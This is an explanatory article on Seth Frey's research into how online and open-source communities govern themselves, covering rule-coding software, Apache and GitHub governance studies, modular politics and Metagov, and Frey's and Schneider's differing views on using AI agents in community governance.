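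| Part of the rule | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The committee | The committee |
| May, should or must | Must | Must |
| Action | Send | Wait |
| Object | A notice to the board | None |
| When and how | After the vote | For 72 hours, before the invitation |

The grammar also has a place for an "or else", the penalty for breaking the rule. This rule has none, so it is a norm and not a requirement. Once many rules are written in this form, a researcher can count how many give power to a committee, or how many use "may" rather than "must".

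Coding thousands of documents by hand would take years. In a 2021 paper on machine coding, Douglas Rice, Saba Siddiki, Frey and two colleagues showed how software could do part of the work. NLP4Gov, a free software library that Frey published with Mahasweta Chakraborti and others in 2024, goes further by using language models to find who does what to whom, and under what conditions, in each sentence. It also records where in the document each part came from, so a person can check it. The AI in this work is a research tool and makes no decisions for the communities.

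### Policy and practice at Apache

Frey applied these methods to open-source software with his doctoral student Chakraborti, the Davis computer scientist Vladimir Filkov, and Charles Schweik of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who had already studied open-source projects as commons. The NSF awarded $3.4 million in 2020 for research on which rules and structures help such projects succeed, and $750,000 in 2022 for research on handing projects over from founders to communities. The partnership with Chakraborti and Filkov later led to the 2025 paper on AI risk disclosure.

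The Apache Software Foundation was a good place to compare written policy with practice. Its Incubator teaches young projects the foundation's methods, then accepts them as full members or retires them. Projects must discuss their business on public mailing lists. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) compared 723,863 emails from developers in 208 projects with 422 rules that software had extracted from 234 Apache policies.

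The software broke the emails into single activities, such as testing a release or calling a vote, and grouped similar ones by topic. Chakraborti and colleagues then measured how often the projects discussed each topic and how closely their descriptions matched Apache's rules. They called the second measure internalisation.

Topics with more rules did not attract significantly more activity (a correlation of 0.23 across 42 topics). But the developers' descriptions were closer to Apache's rules on topics that had more of them (a correlation of 0.74). Chakraborti and colleagues took this to mean that projects follow formal policy where it exists but spend their time on other things. Neither how much attention a project gave to heavily regulated topics nor how far it internalised those policies was strongly related to whether Apache accepted the project.

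The second correlation may partly result from the method. The software scored each activity against the most similar rule on its topic. A topic with 30 rules has more chances of a close match than a topic with three, even if developers pay no more attention to its rules. The analysis also dropped 106 of the 422 rules because the emails hardly mentioned them, and those are probably the rules that developers ignored most. An email can also discuss a rule in Apache's own words even if nobody followed it.

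### Founders and communities on GitHub

Most open-source projects don't belong to a foundation. They begin on GitHub, a code-hosting site where the founder controls everything by default. Frey's collaborator Nathan Schneider calls this arrangement implicit feudalism. Some projects later share power, as the developers of the programming language Python did when they replaced a single leader with an elected board. A growing number of projects write down how they make decisions in a file called GOVERNANCE.md, and GitHub keeps every past version.

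Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, compared the first and latest versions of these files from 637 projects. They used NLP4Gov to extract the roles and actions in each rule, then sorted them into categories. Their first measure was the number of categories that appeared in at least two rules. The second was entropy, which measures how evenly the rules are spread over the categories:

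H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of rules in each category. Entropy is zero if every rule concerns the same role, and it rises as the rules spread out. An invented file with eight rules shows how the two measures differ:

| What the eight rules cover | Count | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on maintainers, 2 on contributors | 2 | 0.81 |
| 4 on maintainers, 4 on contributors | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 on maintainers, 2 on contributors, 2 on a technical committee | 3 | 1.50 |

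The second line adds no role to those in the first but divides attention more evenly. The third line also adds a role.

In the real files, the average number of role categories rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and of action categories from 3.86 to 4.46. Entropy rose slightly for both. Later files tend to be longer, and when Noori and colleagues compared equal numbers of rules from each version, more than half of each increase in the counts disappeared. The balance between "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed. Permissions outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to one, which makes sense in projects that depend on volunteers.

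These changes are small, and the comparisons used at most 266 of the 637 projects. More than half of the projects had first and latest versions dated the same day, and only 279 had changed their file over a longer period. Projects that never wrote such a file, or wrote only one version, are missing from the comparisons.

Noori and colleagues described the pattern as growth by accretion, in which projects keep their original structure and add to it. For example, rules about oversight committees took up a larger share of the later files, while the share about project leaders hardly changed. The later files described shared government in more detail, but the researchers acknowledged that the files don't show how projects behaved. A founder can create committees on paper and still make every decision.

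It also pointed out that projects that do want to share power often lack the software to do so. Python's developers had to collect proposals for their new government through a system designed for technical changes to the language.

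## Metagov, governance tools and the turn to AI

Frey turned to the design of online institutions in 2019, in a paper with P. M. Krafft and Brian Keegan, *"This Place Does What It Was Built For": Designing Digital Institutions for Participatory Change*. It won an honourable mention for best paper at CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers. On his research page, Frey lists it under the question of how to design participation into social systems. He writes there that the Ostroms' work clarifies what goes wrong when designers leave people out of the process for changing rules. His work on this question includes analyses of Minecraft servers, the blockchain network Ethereum, and the software behind Colorado's cannabis monitoring.

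The Minecraft study with Sumner had counted the rules on each server. The new question was who gets to change them.

### Metagov

Frey's main partners in designing alternatives came from Metagov. Metagov traces its origins to a Harvard Law School seminar called "Governing Virtual Worlds". Lawrence Lessig taught the class, Joshua Tan was the teaching assistant, and Louis Kang and Primavera De Filippi were guest lecturers. In 2019 Tan and Kang took their idea for the group to Lessig, De Filippi and Kang's mentor Joi Ito. They planned a collaboration between research centres at Harvard and MIT, but Metagov became an independent non-profit in January 2020. Tan was its first executive director and sat on the first board with Kang, De Filippi and Lessig.

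Frey does not appear in this founding story, nor do two of his later co-authors, Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington. But all three were writing with Tan and De Filippi by 2020. That June, Frey moderated a session on "a governance layer for online communities" at RadicalxChange. That year, the Mozilla Foundation and Creative Commons also gave $80,680 to the Metagovernance Project, Metagov's formal name, through their Grant for the Web. Frey lists the award among his own major grants.

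Metagov's research centers on the grant-funded projects of research directors such as Frey. The group also runs a weekly public seminar where researchers and practitioners present work on governance software, digital constitutions and incidents in online communities. According to Metagov's original statement of purpose, people online can govern themselves only as far as the design of their platform allows. For example, members of a chat group may all want an election, but if the app has no way to transfer the administrator's powers, the result depends on the administrator's goodwill.

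### Implicit feudalism

A gardening club usually has some procedure for replacing its chair, but its group chat probably has none, and whoever created the chat can remove anybody. Schneider finds implicit feudalism in such small chats as well as on large platforms, and notes that people widely tolerate it.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider blames much of the autocracy in online communities on technical expertise. Running an internet server takes skill, so people who had that skill, or could hire someone who did, gained considerable power. They designed online spaces with rigid ranks of permissions like those on a computer, where one account controls what all the others may do. As a result, a community can end up with an autocrat whom nobody chose and who may not want the job.

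### Modular politics

The remedy that Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Politics*, proposed was to let communities assemble a government from interchangeable pieces of software, such as elections, juries and term limits. Frey, Tan and Zhang were the other three authors. Schneider's short example is a group chat whose members want to be able to vote out the administrator. In a chat with 40 members, and with numbers invented for illustration, it would work like this:

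1. The company behind the chat app builds modular politics into it. The company decides which users and actions the system can reach, and includes the power to grant and remove administrator rights.
2. The chat becomes an "Org", a unit with its own members and rules.
3. Somebody with permission adds a petition module and a referendum module, perhaps ones that a gaming community wrote for itself, and links them so that a successful petition starts a vote.
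4. The group chooses the settings, which the proposal calls policies. Ten signatures trigger a vote, and removal needs 60% of the votes cast.
5. The group connects the outcome to administrator rights. If 28 people vote and 18 favour removal, that is 64%, and the software withdraws the rights without anyone's help.

An election module could then choose a successor. The group might also add a monitor, a module that can read information but not change anything, to show how many people vote.

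The weak point is the permission in the third step. Permissions pass down from the platform's operators, and any restriction at the top applies to every group below. If only the administrator can add modules, members need the administrator's consent to add one that lets them remove the administrator. If the company keeps control of administrator rights, the vote is only advisory. Modular politics would therefore make it much easier for someone in charge to share power, but would not help members take power from someone determined to keep it.

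Schneider and four colleagues cited Frey and Sumner's Minecraft study as evidence that amateurs could build a government out of plugins, and that rule by one person or a few emerges online more easily than democracy. They took their theory from Ostrom's circle at Indiana, whose Institutional Analysis and Development framework breaks institutions down into "action situations". These are game-like settings in which people make choices, and they can sit inside larger ones. A module is meant to be an action situation in software. The D in the framework's name originally stood for "Design", and they wanted to use the framework for design.

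### Juries and founders

In a longer invented example, a sculpture discussion group with several thousand members votes to ban obscene pictures. Members then complain that the founders enforce the ban carelessly, so the group adds a jury module. When someone flags a post, it disappears and five randomly chosen volunteers review it. Any juror who supports removal must name the rule the post broke. A single objection restores the post, and without one the removal is permanent.

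The settings of such a module matter as much as the decision to have one. If each of the five jurors independently had a 90% chance of favouring removal, the jury would remove the post 59% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous and 99% of the time if a simple majority were enough. In the example, some members still think the juries censor too much. They fail to abolish the juries but win a vote for a bot that publishes the juries' record, which shows the group which of its rules are unclear.

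Schneider and colleagues did not expect software alone to change a community. They also imagined an open-source founder who sets up elected bodies to make, carry out and review policy, then stays out of office. Developers keep listening to her, and the elected leaders complain that they lack a mandate. The balance of power shifts only after the project starts publishing how much each developer takes part in governance. Frey and his colleagues later encountered the same problem in the GitHub files.

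Communities could move modules from one platform to another, and groups on different platforms could exchange data and decisions. A single company could provide this service centrally, but communities might not trust an outsider with their government. A blockchain would remove the need for a central company, but Schneider and colleagues thought it might be hard to use and would probably require members to buy tokens. They preferred an open standard, a published set of specifications that any developer could follow.

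Frey and his coauthors had no prototype of modular politics. They acknowledged that they had not shown it would make new forms of government easier to invent, or defined which forms it could express. They left security for later and accepted that people could use the modules to build an oppressive regime. They still hoped that flexible tools would lead to more accountability than today's administrator controls, but called this a "suspicion."

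### Voice, levels and composed games

Three later papers address problems that modular politics left open. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, such as players abandoning a badly run Minecraft server, from voice, which means staying and trying to change things. Frey and Schneider published *Effective voice: Beyond exit and affect in online communities* in *New Media & Society* in 2021. Frey groups it with the 2019 paper as work on designing participation into social systems.

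A community on a large platform is also subject to the platform's rules, as a Reddit forum is to Reddit's. Frey addressed this layering of rules with Shagun Jhaver and Zhang in *Decentralizing Platform Power: A Design Space of Multi-Level Governance in Online Social Platforms* (2023).

The remaining problem is mathematical. Schneider and colleagues noted that Ostrom's followers had never worked out exactly how to join small games, or how the result comes to represent a real institution. Frey wrote *Composing games into complex institutions* (2023) with Tan, Jules Hedges and Philipp Zahn, who work on compositional game theory, which builds large games from smaller ones. The paper treats games as parts of a larger structure, like modules in a community's government, whereas in Frey's work with Atkisson on changing rules, players moved from one small game to another. That year the International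 Centre for Mathematical Sciences gave $30,000 for work on applying compositional game theory to governance design.

### AI in Frey's record

AI entered Frey's public record gradually. In his CV, Frey gives these dates and titles:

| Date | Event | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Talk at the AI Objectives Institute, San Francisco | "The commons approach to online self-governance" |
| 2024 | NSF grant, $750,000 | "Designing smart environments to augment collective learning & creativity" |
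| 2025 | Paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | "Responsible AI in the OSS: Reconciling Innovation with Risk Assessment and Disclosure" |
| 15 March 2026 | Talk at Funding the Commons, San Francisco | "This agent could have been an experience" |
| 2026 | Mozilla Foundation award, $50,000 | Democracy x AI Incubator Cohort |

The 2024 talk was part of a series on AI and society, but its title is about self-governance. Frey also spoke about commons governance at Stanford and the Topos Institute that year. He was probably presenting existing work to people interested in AI. The NSF grant came from a programme on learning and "augmented intelligence", but its title doesn't mention AI either.

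The 2025 paper is the first of Frey's listed publications with AI in its title. Mahasweta Chakraborti was the lead author, with B. J. Prestoza, Nicholas Vincent, Vladimir Filkov and Frey as co-authors. The paper came out of Frey's open-source partnership with Chakraborti and Filkov, and none of his modular politics co-authors took part.

Vincent, a postdoctoral researcher supervised by Frey, connects the two groups. He and Zhang helped create Pika (2024), a system that lets non-programmers write rules for software to carry out. Zhang also helped create PolicyKit (2020), an earlier system for building governance in online communities. Frey cites both systems in *When policies are written by humans*, a post about computational law.

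### Work that people should do themselves

On New Year's Day, Frey (2025) wrote in *What if governance technologies are the last thing we need?* that he had been stuck for several years on whether such tools were a good idea at all. People do some tasks for the result and others for what they gain by doing them. If they mistake the second kind for the first, they will automate tasks they should have kept doing themselves.

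His example was taking notes at meetings. A large language model can write a good summary, but the value may have been "less about the notes and more about the taking". He suspected the same of running meetings and reaching agreement. Doing these tasks by hand might keep people in practice at governing themselves. Volunteering for dull work also shows commitment to the group and lets members see who keeps promises and whose notes they can trust. If so, governance technology could be the most counterproductive thing for engineers to work on.

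Frey considered the objection that people freed from chores could learn the same habits from more meaningful work. He replied that skills may not transfer so well from one task to another, and that people also earn respect through drudgery. In the community houses he knew, cleaning the toilets was less pleasant than cleaning the kitchen, and housemates appreciated it more. He also pointed to a case in Ostrom's work in which technical improvements destroyed a commons.

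Frey presented this speculation as a series of "what if" questions. The evidence is mostly personal experience, and chores can also drive people away, as when moderators burn out. But an experimenter could test the idea by giving some new groups an AI note-taker, making others take their own notes, and later asking each group to settle a dispute without help. The argument is also consistent with Frey's own use of language models in research, since no community loses practice when he uses software to read its policies.

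In October 2025 he returned to the subject in the *Scaling Local* interview. The hosts' outline includes "AI as a tool for training future human governors" and, on technology and people, "garbage in, garbage out". Governance Futures summarises him as saying that DAOs, online organisations that use blockchain software to make decisions and manage money, struggle because they lack community managers, not tools. This contrasts with the hopes of 2021, although he and his co-authors warned even then that a government needs more than software. In another post, on adaptive governance, Frey said the "single biggest factor" in whether a decision process works is members' ability to assume good faith in one another.

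### The Mozilla award

The 2026 award supports this approach to AI, at least in its general aims. The Mozilla Foundation chose ten projects from 1,073 applications in 114 countries, according to its *Democracy x AI Cohort*. It gives them a year of coaching and advice through an incubator for projects that have a prototype but can't yet sustain themselves. The foundation holds that AI should help people become better informed and more skilled at democracy without replacing their judgment, and that disagreement and compromise are not inefficiencies to remove. Frey lists the award without naming the project, so it shows that he is working on AI and democracy but not what he is building.

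Metagov has also taken up AI. It has advertised fellowships to make the case for AI as public infrastructure, and another to help prepare for a frontier AI laboratory shared by middle powers. Metagov's programmes are not evidence of what Frey himself thinks of such a laboratory.

Frey has touched on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, in at least one social media post. On 30 October 2025, he shared pages from Ursula K. Le Guin's 1985 novel *Always Coming Home* as her "take on AI Alignment". In the passage he quoted, humans and machines are two species that have grown so far apart that they no longer compete and cooperate only a little, and it is pointless to ask which is superior. Frey didn't say whether he found this likely or desirable. He didn't state a view on catastrophic risk from AI in the post, the titles in his CV don't indicate one, and his work on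 risk disclosure in open-source projects is too narrow to infer one from.

### Schneider's constitutional agents

By 2026 Schneider had also come to doubt that modules were the way to defeat implicit feudalism. He still thought the idea had merit, but wrote that it "has not caught fire as we had hoped". He had tried to build his own version, Modpol, and the difficulty gave him some respect for the simplicity of putting one person in charge. Decidim, a roughly modular platform for citizen participation, needs a government willing to give up some power. Organisations built on Aragon, a similar platform for DAOs, had suffered from hacking and from people exploiting the rules.

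Schneider had long been sceptical of AI as the alternative. Citing recent research at Metagov, he wrote that AI in governance probably just moves human effort from running the group to managing the bots. He also distrusted the biases that models pick up from their training and design. He reluctantly changed his mind after two developments. Anthropic had chosen to guide its Claude models with a long, readable essay called a constitution instead of a list of commands. Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates a person's computer, were also finding that agents could manage technical systems from instructions in ordinary language, though sometimes with chaotic results.

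Schneider therefore proposed constitutional agents, which are bots with administrative powers, each guided by a constitution that its community writes in plain language. In the group chat, members would no longer need to find and connect petition and referendum modules. They would write that ten members can call a vote and that 60% can replace the administrator, and perhaps add what kind of community they want to be. The bot would work out how to apply the constitution using the app's existing features. Members could keep some fixed checks, such as the power to overrule the bot by a large majority.

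The community gives up predictability, because an AI agent can respond differently to identical instructions, while a referendum module always produces the same result from the same votes. In 2021 Schneider wanted rigid software at the base because it leaves no room for power to drift back to people with technical skills. He now thinks a well-written constitution could make up for a model's biases, but he offers no test of this. Power could also drift back to whoever hosts the bot and pays for the model, since that person may be able to switch it off.

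Schneider's agents would manage a community, a role that the outline of Frey's interview rejects for AI. But the members would still have to argue over their constitution and write it, which brings the two positions closer. Schneider is redesigning CommunityRule, his web tool for drafting simple bylaws, to help people write constitutions in clear language. Once the members had finished, though, the agents would take over much of the routine work, and Frey suspects that people learn to govern partly by doing that work themselves.
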